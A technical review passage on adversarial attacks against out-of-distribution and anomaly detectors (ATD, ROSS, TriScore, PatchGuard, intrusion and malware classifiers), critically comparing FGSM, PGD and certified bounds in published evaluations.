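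The comparison slightly favours the older methods, because ATD faced 100 PGD steps and most of the others faced ten. A longer attack could only have lowered their results further, so the uneven testing does not explain ATD's lead. OpenGAN had another advantage because it was run in training mode, as its designers instructed, and this mode lets information leak between images in the same batch. A deployed detector that scores one image at a time would not have that advantage.

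### Attacking the classifier instead of the detector

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also measured how much a classifier-loss attack underestimates the problem by running PGD against the classifier and then against the detector, for both ATD and Shao and colleagues' 2020 open-set defence. The AUROC values match those for attacks on known images alone.

| System | Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Detector AUROC |
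|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues' defence | Classifier | 41.9% | 0.813 |
| Shao and colleagues' defence | Detector | 77.7% | 0.544 |
| ATD | Classifier | 62.2% | 0.918 |
| ATD | Detector | 84.7% | 0.837 |

Each attack mostly damages the component it targets. A tester who attacked only the classifier would conclude that the open-set defence still detects unknown images well, even though an attack on the detector reduces detection to close to chance. Both rows use the same budget and type of attack, so the difference comes from the objective alone.

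Azizmalayeri and colleagues used FGSM only as a transferred attack. They computed FGSM images on seven other detectors and tested ATD on them, because single-step changes tend to transfer better than iterative ones. When both groups of images were changed, ATD's AUROC fell from 0.943 to between 0.865 and 0.928, while PGD applied directly to ATD reduced it to 0.693.

The most damaging FGSM images came from the HAT network, as expected, since ATD extracts its features with a HAT-trained network. The transfer test is a reasonable check for gradient masking, but using it to measure robustness would have greatly overestimated it.

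### AutoAttack on a detector

AutoAttack combines four attacks on classifiers. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one searches for the nearest decision boundary, and one, called Square, tries random changes without using gradients. A tester can apply AutoAttack to a detector by treating the detector as a classifier with two classes, "known" and "unknown", and labeling each image with its true class.

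One of the PGD versions divides its loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. With only two classes there is no third logit, so the tester has to replace that loss.

AutoAttack also stops attacking an image once it has changed the classifier's answer. That is fine for measuring errors at a fixed threshold but misleading for AUROC. In the earlier example, where the known images score 5, 6 and 7 and the threshold is 4.5, AutoAttack might raise the scores of all three unknown images to 4.6 and stop. The detector now accepts every unknown image, yet AUROC is still 1. To find the worst AUROC, a tester has to let each attack continue and keep the highest score it finds.

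RODEO, by Mirzaei and colleagues, is a detector of this two-class kind. They train a network to separate known images from artificial outliers, attack both groups during training, and use the softmax probability of the outlier class as the score. Their robustness tests include PGD with 1,000 steps, AutoAttack and a later variant, Adaptive Auto Attack. All three are iterative, so the results don't show how much of RODEO's vulnerability a single-step attack would find. Mirzaei and colleagues report improvements of up to 50% in AUROC under attack over existing methods.

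Mirzaei and colleagues also found that the choice of training outliers affects robustness. In their setup, ALOE and ATD normally train on TinyImageNet photographs as outliers. Replacing these with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise made both methods much worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack. RODEO instead uses an image generator to turn known images into outliers that still resemble them.

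A simple model explains the effect. Suppose known inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 centred at 0, and unknown inputs follow the same distribution centred at 4. Training on outliers centred at 4 puts the boundary at 2. If an attacker can shift each input by 0.5, the inputs misclassified are those that start within 0.5 of the boundary or on the wrong side of it, which make up 6.7% of each group. Training on outliers centred at 6 moves the boundary to 3. The error rate then falls to 0.6% on known inputs but rises to 30.9% on unknown inputs, and the average rises from 6.7% to 15.7%.

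Mirzaei and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. A detector that tests as robust on one set of unknown images may therefore not be robust on another set closer to the known ones. An average over several datasets can hide this difference. ATD's 0.693 is an average over sets that include handwritten digits, birds and flowers.

### Smoothing the score with random noise

ATD and RODEO require training a new network. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) proposes ROSS, which works with an existing classifier. ROSS adds random noise to 25 copies of an image, computes an ordinary familiarity score for each copy, and takes the median score, m. It also measures the scores' spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the 25 scores from m.

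Known images tend to have steadier scores, so ROSS gives a bonus for steadiness. If m is above a reference value t, set so that 95% of known images exceed it, the final score is

t + (m − t)·(1 + 0.05/MAD)

Otherwise the score is just m. The condition stops ROSS from rewarding unknown images whose scores are steady but low.

The paper tests each direction separately, with 40 PGD steps. The table gives average AUROC on CIFAR-10 for four detectors. PRO and ROSS both start from the generalised entropy score here. PRO deliberately lowers an image's score before comparing it with the threshold.

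| Detector | 2/255, known lowered | 2/255, unknown raised | 8/255, known lowered | 8/255, unknown raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 68.4% | 57.8% | 27.9% | 3.8% |
| ODIN | 69.1% | 52.6% | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| PRO | 81.8% | 73.0% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| ROSS | 78.8% | 78.8% | 56.9% | 54.3% |

PRO performs fairly well when the attack lowers the scores of known images but very poorly when it raises the scores of unknown ones. Testing only the first attack would have made PRO look about as robust as ROSS at 8/255, while testing only the second would have made it look almost as weak as the plain softmax score.

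The paper attributes this to the direction of PRO's own step, and predicts the reverse for ODIN, which raises scores. The CIFAR-10 results don't support the prediction about ODIN, because ODIN, like the plain softmax score, is weaker against attacks that raise scores. On CIFAR-100, PRO loses its advantage altogether at 8/255, where its AUROC is below 4% in both directions.

The noise that makes ROSS more robust also worsens its results on unmodified images. With noise of standard deviation 0.025, its AUROC is 91.2% without an attack and 18.9% when PGD raises the scores of unknown images at 8/255. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the figures are 84.7% and 54.3%. At 0.25 they are 58.8% and 50.5%, so the noise alone removes most of the detector's ability to separate known from unknown images. Even at the chosen setting of 0.1, a threshold that accepts 95% of known images also accepts 88.1%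 of the attacked unknown ones. Attacking known and unknown images at once, as Azizmalayeri and colleagues did, would probably push AUROC below chance.

These results may also be too high, because the 40-step attack targets the ordinary score and not the median or the bonus. Suppose t is 2 and an unknown image has a median of 2.4. If its MAD is 0.1, the final score is 2.6, but if its MAD is 0.01, the final score is 4.4. An attacker can therefore raise the final score a lot by finding a region where the ordinary score is steady, even if it is no higher there, and the 40-step attack is not designed to find such regions.

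The paper reports an adaptive attack on ROSS that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. At 4/255 with five copies, this attack was weaker than the standard one, leaving AUROC about three points higher. The paper takes this as a sign that attacking the ordinary score is the stronger test, but it is at least as likely that the adaptive attack had poor settings. An attacker who targets ROSS can start from the standard attack's image and keep it if nothing better turns up, so a well-run adaptive attack should never do worse. Five copies also give a noisy gradient, particularly for a score that divides by the MAD. The paper does not test FGSM.

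### Seeking misclassification and acceptance together

Attacking the classifier and the detector in separate tests doesn't measure how often the classifier mislabels an image that the detector also accepts. Gursoy and Mansard measured this directly for TriScore, a detector that adds three signals to an existing ImageNet classifier:

- the energy of the logits, after subtracting each class's average logit
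- the fragility of the prediction, estimated from how small a change to the internal features would close the gap between the top class and its rivals
- the amount by which the predicted probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped

TriScore puts the three signals on a common scale and gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for the image. The idea is that an attack which leaves one signal looking normal will probably disturb another.

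The ten attacks in the main benchmark target only the classifier. Against them, TriScore had the highest average AUROC of sixteen detectors on each of the four networks, at 62% to 72%. The table gives TriScore's AUROC for separating unmodified images from attacked ones. Every attack in the table except Carlini–Wagner has a budget of 4/255.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
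| ResNet-50 | 71.2% | 61.6% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| RegNet | 72.1% | 70.6% | 75.4% | 66.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.7% | 59.7% | 64.7% | 54.0% |
| Swin-T | 68.7% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% |

FGSM images are 1.5 to 9.5 points easier to detect than PGD images on every network. But images from AutoAttack, the strongest of these attacks against a classifier, are easier to detect than FGSM images on RegNet and Swin-T. AutoAttack optimises for classifier mistakes, so its strength against classifiers doesn't guarantee that it tests a detector well.

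The FGSM results are also easier to reproduce. On ResNet-50, the softmax detector's AUROC under FGSM was 70.9%, close to the 70.5% in Lorenz and colleagues' study. Under PGD with the same budget, its AUROC was 57.4% here and 4.1% in theirs. A difference in PGD settings, such as the number or size of the steps, could have caused this gap.

For the detector-aware test, Gursoy and Mansard combined both aims in one PGD attack. They first scaled the two gradients to the same length:

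x′ = Π(x + α·sign(∇J/‖∇J‖ + λ·∇s/‖∇s‖))

Without the scaling, λ would be a poor measure of how much each gradient contributes to the attack. If the loss gradient were a hundred times shorter than the score gradient, the classifier's loss would have almost no effect on the attack, even with λ = 1.

The fragility signal already contains a gradient, so differentiating it exactly would require second derivatives. To avoid these, the attack recomputes the inner gradient at every step but treats it as a constant when choosing the direction. It ran for 40 steps with a budget of 4/255 and no restarts, on 2,000 images per network. The next table gives the share of images that the classifier mislabelled and the detector accepted, with the detector's threshold set to flag 5% of unmodified images.

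| Network | λ = 0 (classifier only) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

With the best λ for each network, the attack succeeds on 86% to 99% of images, so using three signals barely protects the detector against an attacker who accounts for all of them.

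The last column shows how a poor choice of λ can hide this failure. Before any attack, the classifiers mislabelled about 24%, 15%, 20% and 19% of these images, which is close to the success rates at λ = 4. At that setting, the attack therefore changes few labels and mostly gets the detector to accept images the classifier already mislabelled. A tester who tried only λ = 4 would measure roughly the classifier's ordinary error rate and might call the system robust. Trying several values of λ is as important here as trying several step sizes with FGSM.

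The classifier-only results also need caution. If the classifier-only attack fooled Swin-T on nearly every image, as the joint attacks did, then TriScore flagged about 84% of the attacked images. Since it flagged only 5% of unmodified images, its AUROC must be at least 0.84 × 0.95, or about 80%. In the main benchmark, however, TriScore's AUROC on Swin-T was at most 71% across the ten classifier-only attacks. Gursoy and Mansard do not explain the difference. The 16.3% figure is probably specific to how they ran this attack, and other classifier-only attacks may evade the detector more often.

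They also tested five other detectors, including the softmax, largest-logit and energy scores, on the images that fooled TriScore. These detectors missed at least 99% of the images, although the attack had not targeted them. Gursoy and Mansard accept that TriScore is not robust to an attacker who knows about it, and claim robustness only against attacks on the classifier. They did not try a one-step version of the joint attack, so it is unknown how much of the failure FGSM would have found.

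### Interval bounds on the score

An attack either finds a harmful image or fails to find one, whereas a certificate proves that no permitted change can push the score past a certain value. The simplest way to obtain a certificate is to replace each pixel with the range of values it may take and carry these ranges through the network.

If each input j to a weighted sum can move by at most rⱼ, the sum can move by at most Σⱼ|wⱼ|·rⱼ. A rectified linear unit replaces negative values with zero, so any negative endpoint of its input range becomes zero in its output range.

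In the two-pixel detector, x₁ − x₂ starts at 0.04 and can move by 0.2 in either direction, so it lies between −0.16 and 0.24. The term max(0, x₁ − x₂) is at most 0.24, and max(0, x₂ − x₁) is at most 0.16, so the score is at most 0.24 + 3 × 0.16 = 0.72. This bound is higher than the true maximum of 0.48 because it adds the largest value of each term, although x₁ can't be above and below x₂ at the same time.

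| Method | Score for the unknown image |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.04 |
| FGSM | 0.24 |
| PGD with enough random starts | 0.48 |
| Interval bound | 0.72 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the certificate proves that the detector refuses every permitted version of the image, while at 0.4, PGD proves that the detector can fail. At 0.6, the detector is safe, but neither method can prove it.

In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer, and the bounds for an ordinary classifier are usually too wide to be useful. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein addressed this in 2020 by making the bound part of training. Their method, GOOD, computes an upper limit on the classifier's confidence that holds for every image within the budget of a training outlier, and trains the network to lower that limit. The guarantees also extended to kinds of unknown images absent from training.

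### Guaranteed AUROC and its cost

To turn these limits into a guaranteed AUROC, the tester gives each unknown image its highest possible score and leaves the known images unmodified. Suppose the known images score 5, 6 and 7. PGD manages to raise three unknown images to 3, 4 and 5.5, while the certificate only proves that their scores can't exceed 4, 6.5 and 8. Known images win eight of the nine pairs against the PGD scores, so AUROC under attack is 0.89. They win four of nine against the certified limits, so the guaranteed AUROC is 0.44. The worst possible AUROC lies somewhere between the two:

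guaranteed AUROC ≤ worst-case AUROC ≤ AUROC under attack

A stronger attack lowers the upper end of the range, and a tighter certificate raises the lower end. The guarantee covers only attacks that raise the scores of unknown images. An attacker who lowers the scores of known images could still do more damage, and ruling that out would also require lower bounds on the scores of known images.

Training for such guarantees forces the network to have low confidence around training outliers, some of which resemble known images so closely that its confidence on known images drops too. GOOD therefore enforces the confidence limit only on the share of outliers for which it is easiest to achieve. Enforcing it on a larger share gives more guarantees but usually makes the network worse on unmodified images.

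Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein reduced this cost in 2022 by separating the two jobs. They trained a small certified network to estimate the probability q(x) that an image is known, and combined it with an ordinary classifier:

P(class k | x) = q(x)·pₖ(x) + (1 − q(x))/K

If the certificate shows that q can't exceed 0.3 anywhere within the budget, then with ten classes no class can have a probability above 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37. This holds even if an attack makes the ordinary classifier completely confident. The classifier needs no special training, and its accuracy on known images stays the same because adding the same amount to every class doesn't change which class comes first. Detection of unmodified unknown images also stays close to that of the best uncertified methods. However, the guarantee is limited by how well the small network can tell known from unknown images.

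### Bounding the robustness of published detectors

ROSS uses the median score over noisy copies of an image, and an existing theorem about median smoothing certifies that part of the method. If the noise has standard deviation σ and an attack changes the image by a Euclidean distance of r, the new median can't exceed the Φ(r/σ) quantile of the original noisy scores, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For r = σ, this is the 84th percentile.

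A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If every one changes by 2/255, the total distance r is (2/255)·√3,072, or about 0.43. With σ = 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, r/σ is about 4.3, so the limit is a score that fewer than one noisy copy in 100,000 exceeds. ROSS draws 25 copies, far too few to estimate such an extreme value, and even with enough copies the limit would probably be too high to be useful. At 8/255, r/σ is above 17 and the certificate has no practical use.

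| Budget | Lower bound on worst-case AUROC | Upper bound from PGD, unknown images raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | about 0 | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0 | 54.3% |

The AUROC values measured for ROSS are upper bounds, and the true worst case could be anywhere below them. The budget would have to shrink to about 0.5/255, half a brightness level per pixel, to bring the limit down to the 84th percentile. The full ROSS score would need a further proof because it also depends on the MAD.

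ATD also has no certificate for its AUROC of 0.693 under PGD, so its worst-case AUROC could be anywhere from 0 to 0.693.

An attack that succeeds on nearly every image leaves much less room for doubt. On ViT-B/16, the joint attack on TriScore succeeded on 86.5% of images, so at most 13.5% can be safe from being both misclassified and accepted at that budget and threshold. On Swin-T, at most 0.7% can be safe, and a certificate could hardly change the conclusion for either model.

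## Anomaly detectors for network traffic, malware and industrial images

Factories and network operators often have a large collection of normal images or records but no set of known classes. An anomaly detector learns from that collection and flags inputs that deviate from it. It gives unusual inputs a high anomaly score, so its familiarity score is the negative of the anomaly score. FGSM applies wherever this score has a gradient, but some systems have no usable gradient. A record altered by FGSM may also describe something that can't exist.

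### Scores learned from normal data

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. If it trains only on normal data, it tends to reconstruct normal inputs well and unusual ones badly. With r(x) as the reconstruction, the anomaly score is

a(x) = ‖x − r(x)‖²

and an attacker who wants to hide an anomaly takes the step

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓa(x))

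Suppose normal records have two equal features, and the autoencoder replaces both features with their average. It reconstructs the record (3, 1) as (2, 2), which gives a score of 2 when the squared errors are summed. The gradient of the score is (2, −2), so moving each feature by 0.4 against the gradient's sign produces (2.6, 1.4), which scores 0.72. With a threshold of 1, the detector flags the original record and accepts the altered one.

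Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of attack in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*. Their data came from an industrial control testbed, where the anomalies were periods of deliberate physical attack and the adversarial changes were meant to disguise them as normal operation. Their defence searches for compressed values that give a better reconstruction of the input than the encoder's own, which can undo a change that worked by misleading the encoder. The search could also improve the reconstruction of a real anomaly, so a tester should check that the defence doesn't lower the anomaly's score.

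A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the normal data. With the common Gaussian kernel, its familiarity score is

s(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ·exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) − ρ

Here the xᵢ are training records, the αᵢ are positive weights, γ controls how quickly a record's influence fades with distance, and the detector accepts x if s(x) is at least 0. The gradient is

∇ₓs(x) = 2γ Σᵢ αᵢ·exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)·(xᵢ − x)

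Each term points from x towards a training record, and nearby records have the most weight. FGSM can therefore push an anomaly towards the normal data without using another model.

Patch comparison is common in industrial inspection. *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) tests AnomalyDINO, a detector that needs only a few normal images and no training. DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, turns each 14 × 14-pixel patch of an image into a list of numbers, and AnomalyDINO stores the lists from the normal images. For a new image, it measures the cosine distance from each patch to the nearest stored patch. The anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances, so even a small defect can raise it.

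Khan and Krawczyk used the gradient of a small model that they added to DINOv2. A tester could instead hold the nearest stored patch fixed and differentiate the distance to it.

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree compares single features with thresholds, so the forest's gradient is zero nearly everywhere and FGSM can't use it. The tester has to run FGSM on a substitute neural network, or surrogate, and then give the altered inputs to the forest.

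### Records that can't exist

Unlike an image, a row of a table can become invalid when slightly altered, because it may no longer describe a possible event. Testers usually standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A step of ε then moves every feature by ε standard deviations, regardless of what the feature represents.

The table shows a network connection before and after a step of 0.1. The connection and the standard deviations are invented. The features are among those in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), where 0.1 is the largest budget.

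| Feature | Before | Standard deviation | Direction | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol (0 = ICMP, 1 = TCP, 2 = UDP) | 1 | 0.6 | up | 1.06 |
| Destination port | 80 | 18,000 | down | −1,720 |
| Forward packets | 3 | 45 | up | 7.5 |
| Backward packets | 2 | 25 | up | 4.5 |
| Duration, seconds | 2 | 30 | up | 5 |
| Packets per second | 2.5 | 200 | up | 22.5 |
| Shortest forward packet, bytes | 60 | 100 | up | 70 |
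| Mean forward packet, bytes | 62 | 120 | down | 50 |
| Longest forward packet, bytes | 66 | 300 | down | 36 |

No connection could produce the new record, because it has a negative port number, half a packet in each direction and a protocol number between those of TCP and UDP. Its features are also inconsistent with each other. Twelve packets in five seconds is a rate of 2.4 packets per second, but the record gives 22.5, and the minimum packet length now exceeds the maximum.

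A more realistic test would let the attack change only what an attacker controls, such as timing and padding. The tester would then round the counts, recalculate the features that depend on others and rescore the record. The attack may no longer work after these repairs. Besides producing a valid record, the connection or program must still cause the intended harm.

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked malware detectors by altering file features, but did not turn the altered features back into working files. They describe their results as an upper bound on how well attacks transfer. The bound holds for the FGSM examples they tested, since those that would survive repair can't outnumber those that fooled the detector, but a different attack might find feasible changes that FGSM missed. An equal budget for every feature is also unrealistic,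 since an attacker who can append data to a file can change its size by far more than 0.15 standard deviations.

### A forest that fails at the smallest budget

Raj and colleagues tested supervised classifiers of network traffic, not detectors trained on normal data alone. Their dataset, ACI-IoT-2023, has about 1.2 million connections in 12 classes, one of which is benign traffic. They compared a random forest with two neural networks at perturbation budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. They attacked the neural networks directly and the forest with adversarial examples generated using the network they call a CNN, although it consists of fully connected layers.

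The forest classified 99.98% of unmodified connections correctly, but its accuracy fell by 73 percentage points under FGSM at ε = 0.01. The CNN was still 95.5% accurate at the same ε. Raj and colleagues attribute the forest's drop to its thresholds, which a tiny change can cross, and recommend CNN-based detectors where attackers are likely.

The malware study gives reason to doubt that thresholds alone explain the collapse. It also attacked a random forest with 30 standardised features through a neural network, and at ε = 0.01 the forest's accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 81.1%.

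The choice of features may explain much of the difference. Raj and colleagues included each connection's timestamp and an identifier converted to an arbitrary integer. If the identifiers were spread evenly over a million integers, a step of 0.01 standard deviations would change a record's identifier by about 2,900. A forest may learn to associate certain identifiers or times with a certain attack, which works well on unmodified test data from the same recording but fails after a small shift. An attacker can't freely choose these values, so part of the measured failure may not correspond to real evasion.

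Surprisingly, the altered records seldom fooled the network used to make them. The forest may therefore be sensitive to small changes in almost any direction, in which case the gradient contributed little. Random changes of the same size are a useful control, because they would do similar damage if the forest were that sensitive.

Raj and colleagues also report "certified robustness" scores, which they calculate as the average distance between records of the same class. The formula does not involve the classifier, so the scores can't certify how it behaves under attack.

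### Malware and a one-class detector

Alevcan and colleagues used about 9,700 training files and 1,195 test files from EMBER2018, a dataset of harmless and malicious Windows programs. They attacked a random forest with 200 trees through a surrogate, a small neural network trained on the forest's predictions. The surrogate classified 74.0% of unmodified test files correctly. The attacks raised the surrogate's loss for the true label, so they pushed both harmless and malicious files towards the wrong label.

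At ε = 0.15, the forest's accuracy fell from 0.882 to 0.471 under FGSM and to 0.563 under PGD. FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD at all eight values of ε, from 0.01 to 0.20. The published attack success rates are the forest's error rates, so they include the 11.8% of files that it misclassified before any attack.

Alevcan and colleagues then tested whether a one-class SVM, trained only on harmless files, would flag the altered files. It flagged 34.1% of unmodified test files and 22.7% of those altered by either attack, so the changes made files look more normal on average. The study reports this change as −33.31%, which is the relative drop, but its own formula gives about −11.3 percentage points.

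This is weak evidence about how the one-class detector would withstand a direct attack, because the gradients came from the surrogate rather than the SVM's score. A direct attack was possible because the SVM's gradient would not have rounded to zero. Two standardised records with 30 features have an average squared distance of about 60, and the study set γ to 0.01, so a typical kernel value is around exp(−0.6), or 0.55. An attack that followed the SVM's gradient would probably have lowered the flag rate further.

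The single flag rate also combines harmless and malicious files. A lower rate is a failure for malicious files but an improvement for harmless ones, so the two need separate figures. FGSM and PGD also gave the same rate, 22.72%, which is odd because they changed the files by different amounts. If the detector scored all 1,195 test files, that rate would correspond to 271.5 files, so the figure needs checking.

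### Why one step may transfer better than ten

PGD is normally at least as effective as FGSM against the surrogate, the model that supplies the gradients, but it may be less effective against another model. The surrogate's gradient reflects both patterns that the two models share and details specific to the surrogate. With more steps, PGD can exploit more of these details and produce an input that fools only the surrogate. FGSM takes only one step, so it is less prone to this.

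If Alevcan and colleagues' explanation for their result is correct, PGD should fool the surrogate more often than FGSM does, and the forest less often. For example, error rates of 95% on the surrogate and 40% on the forest under PGD, compared with 70% and 50% under FGSM, would be good evidence for it.

The study doesn't list the surrogate's error rates, but it lists a transfer score, which is the forest's error rate divided by the surrogate's. Dividing the forest's error rate by this score therefore gives the surrogate's.

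| ε | Forest error, FGSM | Forest error, PGD | Implied surrogate error, FGSM | Implied surrogate error, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 16.0% | 65.9% | 66.1% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 27.8% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 65.9% |

The surrogate's implied error is about 66% for both attacks at every budget. This can't be right, since a budget twenty times larger should fool the surrogate more often, and Alevcan and colleagues describe its error as rising with the budget. They may have divided every result by the same number. Either way, the transfer scores don't show that PGD beat FGSM on the surrogate, so they don't support the claim that PGD overfitted to it.

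PGD took ten steps of ε/4, a total of 2.5·ε, the same rule that Azizmalayeri and colleagues used for images, so its settings were not obviously poor. But it made smaller changes than FGSM, and smaller changes cross fewer of a forest's thresholds. At ε = 0.15, the Euclidean length of PGD's changes was 77.5% of FGSM's. Under PGD, a feature reaches the full ε after four steps if its gradient keeps the same sign, but moves back and forth if the sign keeps changing.

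PGD at ε = 0.15 therefore made changes about as long as FGSM would at ε = 0.116. Interpolating between FGSM's results at 0.10 and 0.15 gives an error rate of about 47.8% at that length. The difference in length would then explain about five of the nine percentage points between the attacks at ε = 0.15. It explains almost none of the gap at ε = 0.20, where FGSM's error rate had already levelled off. Either overfitting or a PGD run that got stuck could account for the rest.

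A better comparison would report both attacks' error rates on the surrogate and set every feature's final PGD change to +ε or −ε, keeping its direction. It would also use several surrogates, because the study trained only one and its significance tests don't measure how much the result varies between surrogates. Alevcan and colleagues recommend FGSM as the preferred method for testing deployed detectors without access to their internals. Their results support including FGSM in such a test, but don't justify leaving out PGD.

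### Few-shot inspection of industrial images

To attack AnomalyDINO, Khan and Krawczyk trained a linear layer on DINOv2 features to tell defective patches from normal ones. They took one FGSM step of 8/255 to raise this layer's loss, then scored the altered image with the original detector. With four normal reference images per product, AnomalyDINO's AUROC fell from 97.6% to 59.7% on the MVTec-AD inspection dataset and from 91.2% to 52.2% on VisA, another inspection dataset.

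More reference images did not help under attack. On MVTec-AD, increasing the number from one to sixteen raised AUROC on unmodified images from 96.5% to 98.3%, but AUROC under attack stayed between 59.7% and 61.8%. The best F1 score over all thresholds, which combines precision and recall, is less informative because about 73% of MVTec-AD's test images are defective, so flagging every image would score about 84%. With four reference images, the attack lowered the best F1 score only from 97.0% to 84.5%.

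The borrowed objective poorly matches the detector's score on defective images, because raising the layer's loss makes defective patches look normal but also makes normal patches in the same image look defective. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,000 patches are defective, with a distance of 0.6, and the rest have a distance of 0.2. If the attack lowers the defective patches' distance to 0.3 and raises the normal patches' distance to 0.5, the image's score falls only to 0.5, because it depends on the ten largest distances. The score would have fallen to 0.3 if the normal patches had not changed.

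Khan and Krawczyk used a better surrogate in a 2026 version of the study. They trained a small network to predict each patch's distance to its nearest stored patch, and its ranking of patches closely matched the true one. A 20-step PGD attack through this network, again at 8/255, reduced AUROC on MVTec-AD to 25.8% with four reference images. The 59.7% from the single-step attack was therefore far from the worst case. Because both the surrogate and the number of steps changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

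The 2026 version also adds a defence that scores several slightly shifted copies of an image and passes the features through a network trained to undo perturbations. With this defence, AUROC on MVTec-AD was 78.2% under FGSM, 76.2% under PGD and 67.1% under an attack adapted to the defence. The FGSM and PGD results are close, but both substantially overstate the detector's robustness.

Khan and Krawczyk also suggest using the scores to detect attacks. They convert each score to a probability of a defect and find that these probabilities are closer to 0.5 after the FGSM attack, so high uncertainty could serve as a warning. This may not work against stronger attacks, which can push the probability far enough past 0.5 that uncertainty is low again.

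### PatchGuard

Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, trained an inspection detector to withstand attacks. Because the training set contained no real defects, they created artificial ones by distorting part of the object in normal images. They trained a vision transformer to find the distorted patches, both in these images and in versions altered by a ten-step PGD attack. They also added a term to the training loss that encourages the network to use information from many other patches when processing each one, which they argue makes it harder to attack.

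PatchGuard was tested against an attack that used 1,000 PGD steps at 8/255 to raise the anomaly scores of normal images and lower those of defective ones. On MVTec-AD, the attack reduced PatchGuard's AUROC from 88.1% to 71.1%. The AUROC of PatchCore, which compares patches with stored normal ones, fell from 99.1% to 3.9%, an almost complete reversal of its ranking. Across eight industrial and medical datasets, PatchGuard averaged 74.1% under attack, compared with 20.9% for RODEO, the next best.

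Two further experiments on MVTec-AD suggest that PatchGuard's robustness depends on both its training and its architecture. When it was trained without attacked images, its AUROC was 94.7% before the attack and 12.9% after it. When it was trained with those images but used a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer, its AUROC was 88.1% before and 27.6% after. Nafez and colleagues list FGSM among their additional attacks but report no result for it, so the study doesn't show how much of PatchGuard's remaining weakness a single-step attack would expose.

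The results for individual products suggest that even 1,000 attack steps missed some failures. The attack raised PatchGuard's AUROC from 71.8% to 79.6% on images of capsules and from 55.4% to 56.6% on images of screws. The strongest possible attack can never raise AUROC, because an attacker can always leave an image unmodified.

The rise could be explained by a mismatch between the attack's objective and the image's anomaly score. The study's main text defines the attack on that score, but an appendix describes an attack on the combined loss of all patches. PatchGuard's image score is the average of its five highest patch scores, so making the normal patches of a defective capsule look defective can keep the score high or raise it, as with Khan and Krawczyk's linear layer. Nafez and colleagues write that PatchGuard also withstood an attack that changed only the defective regions of defective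 images, but they give no figures. Replacing the two improved results with those for unmodified images would lower the MVTec-AD average by only 0.6 points, to 70.5%. A better-matched attack might lower it much further, because the same mismatch could have weakened the attack on every product.
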